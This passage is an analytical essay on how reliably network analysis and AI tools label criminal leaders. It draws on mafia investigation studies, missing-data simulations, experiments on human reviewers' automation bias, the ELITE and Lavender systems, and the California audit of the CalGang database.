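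A simpler test in the same study is better evidence for network analysis. Brunetto and colleagues ranked everyone by the combined cluster score, which can be calculated without telling the software who the bosses are. The top 12 were all bosses, so the list would have been useful to an agency that could watch only a dozen people. Of the top 34, 25 were bosses, compared with 23 for betweenness. But Calderoni had already analysed the same investigation, so the result does not show that the method works elsewhere.

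Brunetto and colleagues also tested whether software could identify which local group a person belonged to. They hid the affiliations of known members and used the software to predict them from the people those members had met. The best version placed about 65 percent of members in the right group. The test covered only known members, so it does not measure how often the software would place an outsider in a group.

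More recent work uses richer models. *Phylogenetic latent space models for network data* (2025) arranges people in the 'Ndrangheta around Milan in a branching tree inferred from their contacts. The model put some bosses in unusual positions, and court documents list those bosses among the supporters of a failed attempt to make the Milan groups more independent of Calabria. The contacts apparently reflected a political split that a chart of offices would not show. This is encouraging, but a match on a few people after the event does not provide an error rate.

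### When the central person is a middle manager

Results for the Sicilian mafia, Cosa Nostra, are more mixed. *Organizing Crime* (2022) analyses 97 people arrested in Operation Perseo, in and around Palermo. Investigators considered 14 of them bosses. Seven of the ten people with the most links were bosses, so a list of those ten would have had 70 percent precision and included half of the bosses. The person with the most links was a 31-year-old boss. A relative of his ranked higher in the organisation but had few links, apparently because he let the younger man handle the contacts.

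These results may make degree look like a better measure of leadership than it is. If the arrest warrant described someone as keeping in touch with the mafia families of a certain district, the researchers linked him to every member of that district whom the warrant identified. A description of someone's senior role could therefore create the links that made him look central. The researchers tried other assumptions about these links and found that the overall structure of the network stayed largely the same.

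*Network Structure and Resilience of Mafia Syndicates* (Agreste, Catanese and colleagues, 2015) found the opposite pattern in northern Sicily. The study used ten years of judicial documents to map links among 104 people, connecting those who had taken part in the same crime or whom police had seen together. Police officers helped identify the leaders, who had the fewest links. Ranking people by degree, or number of links, would have directed investigators away from the bosses. The two studies may disagree because they define links differently. A boss who stays away from crimes has few co-offenders, but an arrest warrant can still describe his contacts.

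In drug trafficking, the most central people are often middle managers. Calderoni describes an earlier study of two mafia groups in which high betweenness was associated with running the smuggling operations, not with having the highest criminal status. High-status members kept their distance from the daily work to avoid detection. Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd (2025), in *The Game is the Game*, reviewed the research and concluded that key players tend to be people of medium status who organise everyday tasks. They also mention the criminologist Paolo Campana's example of a human trafficking network in which the "madams" were prominent but had few direct contacts. Campana warns against relying on structural measures without qualitative evidence.

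The choice of court record can hide this problem. In *Strategic Positioning in Mafia Networks*, another analysis of two 'Ndrangheta groups, Calderoni found that centrality was closely associated with a person's task and place in the hierarchy, and that these were also associated with accusation, arrest and conviction. High social status had only a limited association with centrality or the outcome of the case. If a test treated every conviction as a success, finding the people police already tend to catch would count in a method's favour, even though both the method and the police missed some of the most respected members.

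Finding the middle manager may be enough for an agency that wants to disrupt a group. *Using social network analysis to combat organized crime* argues, as Sparrow did, that removing a less visible but central person can weaken a network more than arresting its leader.

### Applying the Infinito model to more people

Suppose an agency applied the Infinito model to 10,000 people, 33 of whom were leaders. If the model still found two-thirds of the leaders and wrongly flagged 5 in every 182 other people, it would flag 22 leaders and about 274 non-leaders. Precision, the share of flagged people who were leaders, would fall from 81 percent to 7 percent because leaders would be a much smaller share of the people examined. Overall accuracy would still rise from 92.6 to 97 percent.

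The figure of 274 is very uncertain. Five errors among 182 people are consistent with a true false-positive rate of about 1 to 6 percent, which would mean roughly 120 to 620 wrong labels. Most of the 182 were mafia members, so the rate mainly measures how often the model wrongly labeled ordinary members as officers. Four known outsiders are too few to show how often the model would wrongly label an innocent person. Most of the public never attends a meeting with mafia members, so the rate could be lower in a general population. It could also be much higher for a priest, restaurant owner or local politician who knows several groups that do not otherwise meet.

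These people entered the data because investigators already had a reason to look at them or at someone they met. *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms* (2026), which uses data from another Sicilian mafia case, acknowledges that its data are biased towards known criminals and omit people whom police never identified. Calderoni and Superchi argue that their four investigations were long, aimed to map the hierarchy and mostly ended in convictions, so they probably did not miss enough people to change the findings.

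A better test would be to fit the formula to one investigation and apply it to another. Calderoni and Superchi had the data to do this but fitted a new formula for each case, and the weights differed. In the model with every measure, higher betweenness raised the odds of being a leader in Crimine and Infinito, made almost no difference in Minotauro and slightly lowered the odds in Aemilia. The Aemilia estimate is unreliable because that case had only six leaders and its measures overlapped heavily. Still, the variation is a reason to doubt that weights from one case would work unchanged in another, even within the same mafia.

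### The case for using the scores as leads

Calderoni proposes that police use scores to decide whom to watch or check next, to "verify and improve the prediction", and does not propose convicting anyone because of a score. Police can observe who attends a meeting more easily than they can get a court's permission for a wiretap, and the results could help them decide which wiretaps to request. Meetings may also reveal a boss who avoids the phone. Calderoni and Superchi add that a standard formula leaves less to an analyst's discretion than methods that assign points for a person's skills or status.

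This argument is strong for a case like Infinito. If about four in five names are right, and a mistake means some extra surveillance of a person who already attends mafia meetings, the scores are a sensible way to decide where to assign limited staff. Calderoni and Superchi also suggest that some of the people wrongly flagged may be ambitious younger criminals or former bosses, who would still interest the police. That is plausible, but they do not report how many were. Calderoni acknowledged in 2015 that the method's value in real operations had yet to be shown.

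The argument is weaker when a score helps to restrict someone's freedom. Calderoni suggests that meeting data could help authorities choose candidates for "special surveillance", an Italian court order that can last up to five years and does not require a conviction. It can forbid people to associate with convicted criminals or to leave home without informing the police, and those who break its terms can go to prison. Calderoni expects investigators to gather evidence for the court after the analysis identifies a possible leader. That evidence could reveal a mistake about the person's role only if it included more than further records of the same meetings.

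## Simulations of missing and mistaken links

In the seven-person network, where D connects two groups of three, one clerical error can change who looks important. Suppose an officer records a contact between B and F that never took place. D's betweenness falls from 9 to 2, because many of the shortest paths between the two groups now run through B and F. They scored 0 before the mistake and now share first place with 4 each. (Where two paths are equally short, each counts as half.)

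| Person | True betweenness | Betweenness with the false link |
|---|---|---|
| A, G | 0 | 0 |
| B, F | 0 | 4 |
| C, E | 8 | 2.5 |
| D | 9 | 2 |

Thirteen pairs in this network have no contact, so an officer could record 13 different false links. Nine of these would each move D out of first place, and the other four would give D a false contact. Missing links do less harm here. D would lose first place if the police missed either of D's two links, but would keep at least a share of it if they missed any one of the other six.

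Researchers test real networks in much the same way. They assume that a known network is complete, remove part of it, and compare the result with the original. In *Effects of missing data in social networks*, Kossinets (2008) used this method on a network of scientists who had written papers together and found that the choice of whom to include could dramatically change statistics about the whole network. The reliability of a leader label depends more narrowly on whether such errors change one person's rank.

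### Missing people and missing links

In *Criminal Networks Analysis in Missing Data scenarios through Graph Distances* (2021), Ficara, Cavallaro and colleagues removed up to 10 percent of the links or people from nine criminal networks, including one from Operation Infinito. They scored how similar each incomplete network was to the original, with 1 meaning identical. The score stayed at 0.8 or higher when they removed 2 percent of the links, but fell to about 0.2 when they removed 2 percent of the people.

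Leaving a person out of the network also removes all of their links, so some difference is expected. The score also compares how closely every pair of people is connected, so one isolated person changes the result for every pair they belong to. A low score therefore does not mean that somebody else has become the most central person.

In *Garbage in Garbage out*, Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025) tested whether police could break up a network by arresting its most important members. They used four networks of 17 to 139 people: a London youth gang, an 'Ndrangheta network, a New York cocaine ring and the Madrid train bombers. They ranked the members using nine methods, from simple degree to a neural network trained to find key players. They then removed people from the top of each ranking and tracked the size of the largest group still connected.

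Yeung and colleagues repeated the exercise after hiding a random share of the people, with 1,000 runs for each method and each level of missing data. Hiding 20 percent was enough to severely impair the leading methods. They gave each run a score that is close to 0 if the network collapses after a few arrests and higher if it holds together. For the 'Ndrangheta network, the average score was 0.33 with complete data, and their regression implies that it rises by roughly 0.14 when 20 percent of the people are hidden.

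Wrong links mattered less. One wrong link per person made little difference to any of the networks. With two, the New York ring became noticeably harder to break up, while the London gang barely changed. The New York ring had only 40 links among 28 people, compared with 315 among 54 in London. A wrong link can matter more where there are few real ones, as it did with B and F.

Yeung and colleagues did not compare the rankings with a list of leaders, so these results do not show how often a leader label is wrong. Arresting D would split the seven-person network in two whether D was a boss or a courier. Police might also correctly identify the boss and still fail to break up the group, because members they don't know about may keep everyone else connected.

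### A stable average can hide a wrong name

Catlin and colleagues came closer to testing individual scores, using 128 people and 280 links from Operation Cicala, an Italian investigation of cocaine and hashish smuggling. They used Katz centrality, which counts the routes from a person through the network and gives longer routes less weight. A dynamic version also accounts for the order of contacts, since nobody can pass on a message before receiving it.

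The researchers then assumed that any two people without a recorded contact might have had one. They set one probability of a missed contact for people under surveillance, who made up 65 percent of the network, and another for everyone else. In comparing the new rankings with the old ones, they gave more weight to changes near the top. The ordinary ranking was fairly stable until they had altered about 20 percent of the network. The dynamic ranking was less certain, particularly for people who had not been under surveillance.

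This stability is less reassuring than it sounds because of how Catlin and colleagues simulated the errors. They used a formula that adds every possible link at once, weighted by its probability, instead of drawing random links many times. Consider degree, the number of contacts a person has. If every missing link has a 20 percent probability, a person with 29 contacts gains 20 percent of the 98 they lack, for a total of 48.6, and a person with 10 contacts rises to 33.4. Nobody can overtake a person who started with more contacts. Katz centrality is more complicated, although Catlin and colleagues report no substantive difference between the two measures in their tests. An average over all possible mistakes can hide how an actual mistake affects particular people.

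### When the gaps are at the edges

*Do all the pieces matter?* (Berlusconi, 2012) provides the strongest evidence that key people remain visible. In Operation Oversize, an investigation of an 'Ndrangheta group in northern Italy, the wiretap records covered 182 people, the arrest warrant 146 and the judgment 89. The people missing from the later records were mostly marginal. Those who remained in the judgment averaged 4.4 contacts in the wiretap records, compared with 1.1 for those who did not.

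Berlusconi then simulated this pattern in five networks by removing between 5 and 50 percent of the people, with the least connected most likely to be removed. The table gives the results for betweenness over 1,000 runs at each level of removal.

| Network | People | Correct person ranked first, 5% removed | Correct person ranked first, 50% removed | First-ranked person in true top three, 50% removed |
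|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversize | 182 | 28% | 5% | 86% |
| Caviar | 110 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Siren | 44 | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Togo | 33 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Ciel | 25 | 66% | 62% | 99% |

A list of three names would therefore be quite dependable even with half the people missing, but labelling the first person on it "leader" would be much riskier. In Oversize, leaving out one person in 20 put the wrong person first in 72 percent of runs. Berlusconi suggests that two people in that network had similar scores and could easily swap ranks. In Caviar, a Montreal drug-importing network, the best-connected person had links to 60 of the 109 others, so modest gaps in the data could not change the result.

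Berlusconi's results look much better than those of Yeung and colleagues partly because the studies simulated different gaps in the data. Removing people at random can delete the best-connected members, whereas Berlusconi's method usually kept them. The studies also measured different outcomes, and one person can stay near the top of a ranking even when arresting the top-ranked people no longer breaks up the group. Network size alone does not explain much of the difference, since the largest network in Berlusconi's test was also the least stable.

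Which kind of gap is more realistic depends on where the information was lost. Selective gaps match what is lost when a court summarises wiretaps, because judges have little reason to discuss someone who bought drugs once. They are a poor match for what the wiretaps themselves missed, because a simulation that mostly removes marginal people cannot reproduce the effect of bosses who stay off the phone, like those missing from Calderoni and Superchi's wiretap networks.

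### Three pictures of one gang

Rostami and Mondani's study of a Stockholm street gang shows how large the gaps can be in practice. The surveillance register linked 234 people and the co-offending records 311, but only 64 people appeared in both. Turning one network into the other would take 1,045 additions and deletions, or 82 percent of the number needed if the two had nothing in common. Most of the simulations alter their networks far less than this.

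In 2010 police intelligence placed three men, M1, M2 and M3, at the top of the gang. M1 ranked first or second on both degree and betweenness in both networks, so an analyst using either one would have picked him out. M2 looked central only in the co-offending records. When Rostami and Mondani merged the two networks, he fell to tenth on betweenness, so adding data made a man the police considered a leader look less important.

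The sources also differed on how the gang was organised. The intelligence assessment divided it into two groups, one under M1 and the other under M2 and M3, while the co-offending records contained links between them. An analyst with only one of the datasets could not have noticed this difference. Rostami and Mondani conclude that the datasets produce "fundamentally different pictures" of the same gang.

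### How a guess becomes a contact

Link prediction estimates which unrecorded contacts probably exist. The simplest method counts how many contacts two people share, on the theory that people with many mutual contacts probably know each other. *Link Prediction in Criminal Networks* (Berlusconi, Calderoni and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to the Oversize wiretaps, in which 16,224 pairs of people had no recorded call. It predicted links for the 17 pairs with at least three shared contacts. With a minimum of two, it would have predicted 100 links.

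The researchers checked the court files and judged 16 of the 17 predictions likely to be right. This is encouraging, but it is not proof of 16 contacts. One prediction linked a suspect's wife to the dealer who sold her husband cocaine, and the researchers say only that the two may have known each other. Three others linked drug retailers partly because they bought from the same wholesalers, which is close to the pattern that produced the predictions. A different method suggested 12 more links, but the files contained no strong evidence for them. This counts slightly in favour of the first method, since it suggests that the researchers would not have accepted just any guess.

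Berlusconi and colleagues also give the 17 predictions a "reliability" of about 0.90. This means about 90 percent of the recorded links joined people with fewer than three shared contacts. It does not mean each prediction has a 90 percent chance of being right.

They propose using predicted links to decide where to send investigators. This is a reasonable use, because courts have safeguards against wrong accusations but police have few ways to discover what they have missed. The analysts Sparrow described could draw an unconfirmed relationship as a dotted line, but a table with only two columns of names has nowhere to mark a link as unconfirmed. If an analyst saves a predicted link without labelling it, the next centrality calculation will treat it as a real contact. The saved link will also create new shared contacts, which can lead to more predictions.

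Guesses based on shared contacts can also hide brokers. C and E both know D, so the software might predict that C and E know each other. Recording that link would reduce D's betweenness to 0. Berlusconi and colleagues noticed a similar problem with the less successful method. It predicted a link between two people whom a third seemed to connect, but the researchers thought the two might have had no direct contact because the third person acted as their go-between.

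### One person or two

The simulations also assume that each point in the network is one person. Berlusconi warns that the registered holder of a phone may not be the person using it, and that criminals often keep separate phones for different contacts. Suppose D uses one phone to call C and another to call E, and the police don't realise that both belong to D. D will appear in the network as two people, each with one contact and a betweenness of 0.

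Merging two people's records by mistake can create a leader who does not exist. A and G each have two contacts and a betweenness of 0. If software merges them because their names are similar, the combined record has four contacts and a betweenness of 3.5, the highest on both measures.

Uncertain identities are common in real files. Of the 58 Oversize links that disappeared between the wiretap records and the arrest warrant, 11 involved someone the police had not identified. These people appear in the transcripts as "male voice" or "female voice", or under a name or nickname heard on the call.

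Network analysis can help detect aliases, because two records with very similar contacts may belong to one person. They may also belong to two brothers who deal with the same people, so a match needs confirmation from other evidence. None of the simulations described here merged two people into one record or split one person into several, so they don't show how identity errors would affect their rankings.

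### People who are watched look more important

Investigators usually begin with a few suspects and then add the people those suspects talk to. *Key aspects of covert networks data collection* (Diviák, 2022) discusses the resulting "spotlight effect", in which the data revolve around the people the police chose to watch. Suppose two men each have 20 criminal contacts, but the police tap the first man's phone and not the second's. They might record 18 of the first man's contacts and only four of the second man's, from calls to or from other tapped phones.

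Using such totals to decide whom to watch next would create the circularity that Sparrow described, and later studies have found signs of it. Rostami and Mondani say that the Swedish police more often followed people they considered central. In Oversize, people with more contacts were more likely to be arrested (a correlation of 0.59) and convicted (0.26). Berlusconi suggests that these people may have been more active criminals, or that they may have been the ones whose phones the police tapped. To the extent that the second explanation is true, an arrest or conviction does not independently confirm that the ranking was right.

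The effect should weaken in a long investigation that moves beyond its first targets. Researchers can also correct for it if they know whom the police were watching. Diviák cites a study of organised crime in Chicago during Prohibition that adjusted statistically for Al Capone because all of its information centred on him. But the simulations cannot measure how the effect builds up, because they start with a fixed network and the ranking never affects which data the police collect next.

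### The true network

Every simulation starts with a network that is treated as true and then alters it. In these studies of crime, that network comes from the police or the courts. If the 'Ndrangheta network had already been missing a fifth of its members, Yeung and colleagues would have measured the effect of losing a fifth of the remaining members. Diviák points out that a recorded contact usually has some evidence behind it, whereas researchers rarely confirm that an unrecorded contact did not happen. Diviák also cautions that a measure can be robust for a network as a whole without being robust for the individuals in it.

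The supposedly true network also depends on whom researchers include. In one analysis that Diviák describes, adding associates to the network of the September 11 hijackers raised the average number of contacts from 2.84 to 4.77.

The Caviar network, which did well in Berlusconi's test, originally had 318 names from surveillance. According to Ficara and colleagues, the final version left out 208 people who were not implicated in the trafficking. Most of them had only been mentioned in conversations, while others were relatives or legitimate business people with no clear role. A simulation using the remaining 110 can show how often one of them would wrongly outrank another, but not how often one of the 208 would have ranked first.

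## Studies of whether human reviewers catch wrong labels

When critics point out that these tools make mistakes, agencies usually answer that the software only makes suggestions and a person decides. The simulations cannot test that answer because they include no human reviewer who could check a file and find, for example, that a supposed leader is only someone's cousin.

Researchers who study people working with machines worry in particular about automation bias and selective acceptance. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. Selective acceptance is the tendency to follow advice that matches what one already believes and discount the rest.

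### Wrong advice in an experiment

Some of the best recent data come from *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

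On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice for themselves, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made little difference to civilians.

These percentages leave out people who were already wrong before the wrong advice confirmed their answer. The last row of the table includes them, assuming first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds.

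| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer to match wrong AI advice | 8% | 18% |
| Wrong in the end, after wrong AI advice | 31% | 66% |

On that assumption, even the cadets would have accepted nearly a third of the machine's mistakes, mostly because they had made the same mistakes. Their review would still help. If reviewers of the 4,900 phones in the SKYNET example approved every real courier and 31 percent of the other people, precision would rise from 10 to 27 percent.

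The rate may not carry over to police work. The pictures contained the answer, but a chart of D's contacts does not show whether D is a lawyer or a boss. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. They think West Point's training helps explain the cadets' results but cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The civilians came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It found that people with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

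Reviewers can also reject correct advice. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it and shot the plane down. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups in their experiment rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

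### Advice that matches a hunch

*‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, describes a more realistic test of selective acceptance, conducted with 124 Dutch police officers in 2021. Each officer received up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two places to wait for them. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place police would favour. For the robbery, it was the one near the highway, because such robbers usually leave in fast cars.

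Officers rated their trust in advice on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 for advice that matched professional judgment and 4.7 to 5.0 for advice that did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. The abstract's conclusion that officers "do not blindly trust AI technologies" seems fair. The further claim that officers trust *only* advice that confirms their views goes too far, because the gap is small and even advice that did not match professional judgment scored above the middle of the scale.

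Neither location was correct, so the experiment could not measure how often officers caught a mistake. It does suggest that human review may remove absurd errors but miss plausible ones. If an officer already suspects a young man of belonging to a gang, a false link between him and a gang member will look like confirmation. The same officer would probably question a link between the gang and a retired judge.

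*Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) found selective acceptance in an experiment with 904 citizens but not in a later one with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were more alert because they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Neither group showed automation bias.

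Adding an explanation to the advice made no significant difference to officers' trust in the study by Selten and colleagues. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a predictive-policing study that included 12 retired Dutch officers, explanations increased the expert users' trust without improving their decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked people to check the work of AI agents. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The participants were not police analysts, but the result suggests that a review system should not be judged by how its users feel about it.

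### Analysts at work

Specialists with time and good records can be much more careful. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency using software that looks for sexual offences committed by the same person. For each of up to three real cases, the software listed the 20 offences most likely to be connected. The analysts could also open a table, independent of the AI's predictions, showing what the offender did in each crime.

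The reviewers opened that table at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions. Eye-tracking showed that they looked most at the case reference number, which they used to retrieve fuller records from other systems. They also noticed that one of the tool's charts displayed incorrect data, so the researchers had to discard the results for that chart. This is direct evidence that reviewers can catch a fault in a system they are using.

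The study is weaker evidence that analysts catch wrong links. Every list contained at least one offence that was connected to the case, but Woodhams and colleagues do not report how often the analysts found it or accepted a false one. The analysts were volunteers and worked with two researchers in the room. Their habits also varied a great deal. One opened the table 38 times in a session, while another opened it once, for 11 seconds.

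Older fieldwork found that some police and court staff resisted predictive software. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who studied the Los Angeles Police Department, and Angèle Christin described how staff ignored the software or obscured the data it relied on. The staff feared losing their skills and being supervised more closely by managers. Their resistance shows that officers do not simply obey a computer, but it does not show that they find its mistakes.

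For *Social network analysis as a tool for criminal intelligence* (2018), Morgan Burcher and Chad Whelan interviewed analysts at two Australian state law enforcement agencies about network analysis. They concluded that how an agency is organised can limit what analysts achieve with the method as much as the nature of criminal networks does. Interviews like these can identify obstacles to careful work but cannot measure an error rate.

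### When AI writes the summary

A reviewer may now receive a written summary as well as a score or a chart. No public experiment seems to have tested whether officials catch known mistakes in AI-written summaries of case files. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) does not test reviewers, but it warns that an omission or an invented detail could strengthen a weak case or weaken a strong one, and that safety filters might remove swearing from a witness's words.

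Such errors matter especially for leader labels, because what people said is often the best evidence of who gives the orders. A summary that attributes an instruction to the wrong speaker can make a messenger look like a leader. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI for police video, counts attributing another speaker's threats to a suspect among the worst possible errors. It also finds that agencies and researchers have judged such tools on user acceptance and time saved rather than on whether the output accurately reflects the footage.

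*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on AI in investigations, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible systems. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test in which ten expert reviewers judged deceptive cyber-threat reports genuine as often as they did authentic ones. Ten reviewers are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but the result is not encouraging.

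### An ELITE lead in Oregon

Court testimony can show how officers used a tool on a particular day, but not how often they would catch its mistakes. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses ELITE, a tool developed by the data company Palantir. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, the tool maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each and gives a confidence score for the person's current address. ELITE does not identify criminal leaders, but its users, like those of tools that do, must decide whether to act on a score based on someone else's data.

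Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, reports that an ICE officer testified in a lawsuit over arrests in Woodburn, Oregon. The officer attributed the raid to an "ELITE lead" but did not know what data the system used for its recommendations. Laperruque concludes that the AI rating drove ICE's actions. But according to the Daily Beast, the officer also testified that the app could show 100 percent and still be wrong, and that "you still do your checks".

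The judge's opinion of February 2026 describes some of those checks. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, officers saw a man get into a van, ran its number plate and found that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving. Another officer used a facial recognition app on a photograph of the woman who later brought the case. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure it was her. A second search returned somebody else. In each check, officers consulted another database but did not establish who the person was.

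One witness said that ELITE leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate", which is worrying but isn't a measured error rate. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, the judge temporarily barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon without first assessing whether the person was likely to escape, and the government appealed in April 2026. The ruling did not decide how accurate ELITE is.

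The Department of Homeland Security says ELITE produces standardised addresses and is not supposed to be a "principal basis" for legally significant decisions. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) points out that this description exempts ELITE from the stricter rules for "high impact" AI. The safeguards for human review are not public. The department's description may be accurate if officers verify each lead independently, but the checks in Woodburn make that harder to believe.

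### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender is a military system that Israel has used in the war in Gaza, where mistakenly approving a target can kill someone. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) summarised their claims that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. Longreads (2024) quotes one source who described human reviewers as a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that the target was male.

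The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that a strike would comply with international law and the military's own restrictions. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

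The two accounts conflict less directly than they seem to, because the military describes what its rules require and the sources describe what they did. An order to investigate each target does not show that analysts had time to do so, and the 20 seconds one officer described may not be typical of other officers' checks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, suggests that if the checks were this short, automation bias, pressure to approve targets and fatigue probably all contributed.

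If the sources are right that each review took 20 seconds, 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours in total. The sources also said Lavender was 90 percent accurate. If that is right and means nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 were not. Checking that a target is male would remove any women among them, but not men wrongly listed because of their phones or contacts, or men with no role in an armed group.

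### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error about a person's role, a reviewer needs records beyond the links used to produce the score. The British analysts could retrieve such records. The officer in Oregon did not know what sources his score came from, so he could check the address but not how the score was produced.

Reading records takes time that the tool was often supposed to save. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (2025), a study of American public defenders, notes that checking an AI system's reading of video could require watching hours of footage, which would defeat the purpose of using it. At half an hour each, the 4,900 phones in the SKYNET example would take 2,450 hours, more than a year's work for one analyst. An agency without enough analyst time could shorten the list, but shortening the review instead would leave most of the errors in place.

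Reviewers also need to be free to reject a lead. An ICE agent in the Oregon case testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Under such a target, an agent who rejects a doubtful lead has to find another before the shift ends. The experiments put no such pressure on participants, so they may overstate how independent reviewers are at work.

Feedback is probably the hardest condition to meet. The West Point cadets learned immediately whether each practice answer was right. An analyst who wrongly approves a name for surveillance may never find out, because the person being watched does not know to complain, and an investigation that finds nothing can look like a sign that the person is a careful criminal. Unless the agency reviews a sample of old decisions and establishes which were correct, an analyst can make the same mistake for years while believing they are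 gaining expertise.

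## Audits of police gang databases and risk lists

Auditors can check whether analysts approve wrong labels by comparing a sample of old entries with the paperwork behind them. State auditors did this for CalGang, a database of suspected gang members that police forces across California share. Officials also examined the rules, data and uses of London's Gangs Matrix and Chicago's Strategic Subject List. All three systems listed or scored people partly because of their associations. Officers chose the people in CalGang, software calculated the Chicago scores, and the London police kept a list of names with a risk rating for each.

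The police did not use these databases and lists mainly to identify leaders. But an analyst who maps a gang usually starts from a list of its members, and each person wrongly listed adds their contacts to the map.

### Checking CalGang against the files

According to the California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), police value CalGang because it shows a suspect's encounters with officers elsewhere in the state and helps agencies work together on cases. Each entry refers to documents such as arrest reports and field notes. In November 2015, the database had records on more than 150,000 people.

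An officer generally had to find that a person met two of ten criteria before adding them as a gang member. The criteria included admitting membership, having gang tattoos, wearing gang clothing, spending time in a gang area and being seen with documented gang members. Officers cited association with documented members for 44 percent of people when first adding them. A young man who chatted with a listed neighbour on a corner that the police considered gang territory could therefore meet two criteria without doing anything illegal. Once he was in the database, being seen with him could count towards adding someone else.

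The auditors selected 100 people, 25 from each of four agencies, and compared all 563 criteria in their entries with the source documents. They found inadequate support for 131 of the criteria, or 23 percent. Many entries listed several criteria, so most people still qualified, but 13 of the 100 did not. The table shows some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Entries checked | Unsupported | Share unsupported |
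|---|---|---|---|
| Named by a reliable informant | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Arrested for a typical gang offence | 70 | 29 | 41% |
| Seen with documented gang members | 98 | 28 | 29% |
| Admitted being a member | 136 | 31 | 23% |
| Gang tattoos | 104 | 16 | 15% |
| Seen in gang areas | 63 | 6 | 10% |

The 28 unsupported associations are link errors, or at least links that nobody could verify. The files did not show that the companions were gang members, and some did not mention a companion. For nine of the 29 unsupported arrest entries, the auditors found no arrest. When they asked Los Angeles police about an informant who did not appear in the file, an administrator replied that the "reliable source would be the officer making the determination".

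One man was in CalGang partly because he had supposedly admitted his membership during an interview at the Sonoma County jail. The interview record showed that he had said he was not currently a member and had asked not to be housed with the gang. The only criterion with any support was association, because an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented gang member had left.

The 13 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for all 150,000 people, because the auditors did not choose the four agencies at random and seven of the 13 unsupported people came from the Sonoma sample. Even a random sample of 100 with 13 failures would be consistent with a true rate between about 7 and 21 percent.

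The figure also does not measure how often people were wrongly labeled as gang members. The auditors accepted an officer's written judgment that a tattoo or style of dress was gang-related, so the 87 people who passed could include some whom officers had misjudged. Some of the 13 who failed could be gang members whose entries were poorly documented, since agencies sometimes said that they could have cited other observations in the same files. To measure the error rate, the auditors would have needed independent evidence of who belonged to each gang.

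### Old entries and weak checks

CalGang contained 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when the police added them, and 28 of these were recorded as having admitted to being gang members. The birth dates were presumably typing errors, but a wrong date of birth makes it easier to confuse two people with the same name.

The software was supposed to delete a person's entry after five years unless the police added new evidence. More than 600 people had deletion dates later than this rule allowed, and 257 of them were due to stay in the database for over a century. In one case, somebody entered a date in the year 9992, which postponed deletion until 9997.

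The police's own checks were unlikely to catch much of this. Regional administrators reviewed about 330 records a year statewide, and each reviewed records from their own region. In Sonoma, the sergeant responsible for auditing his agency's records had entered about 95 percent of them himself.

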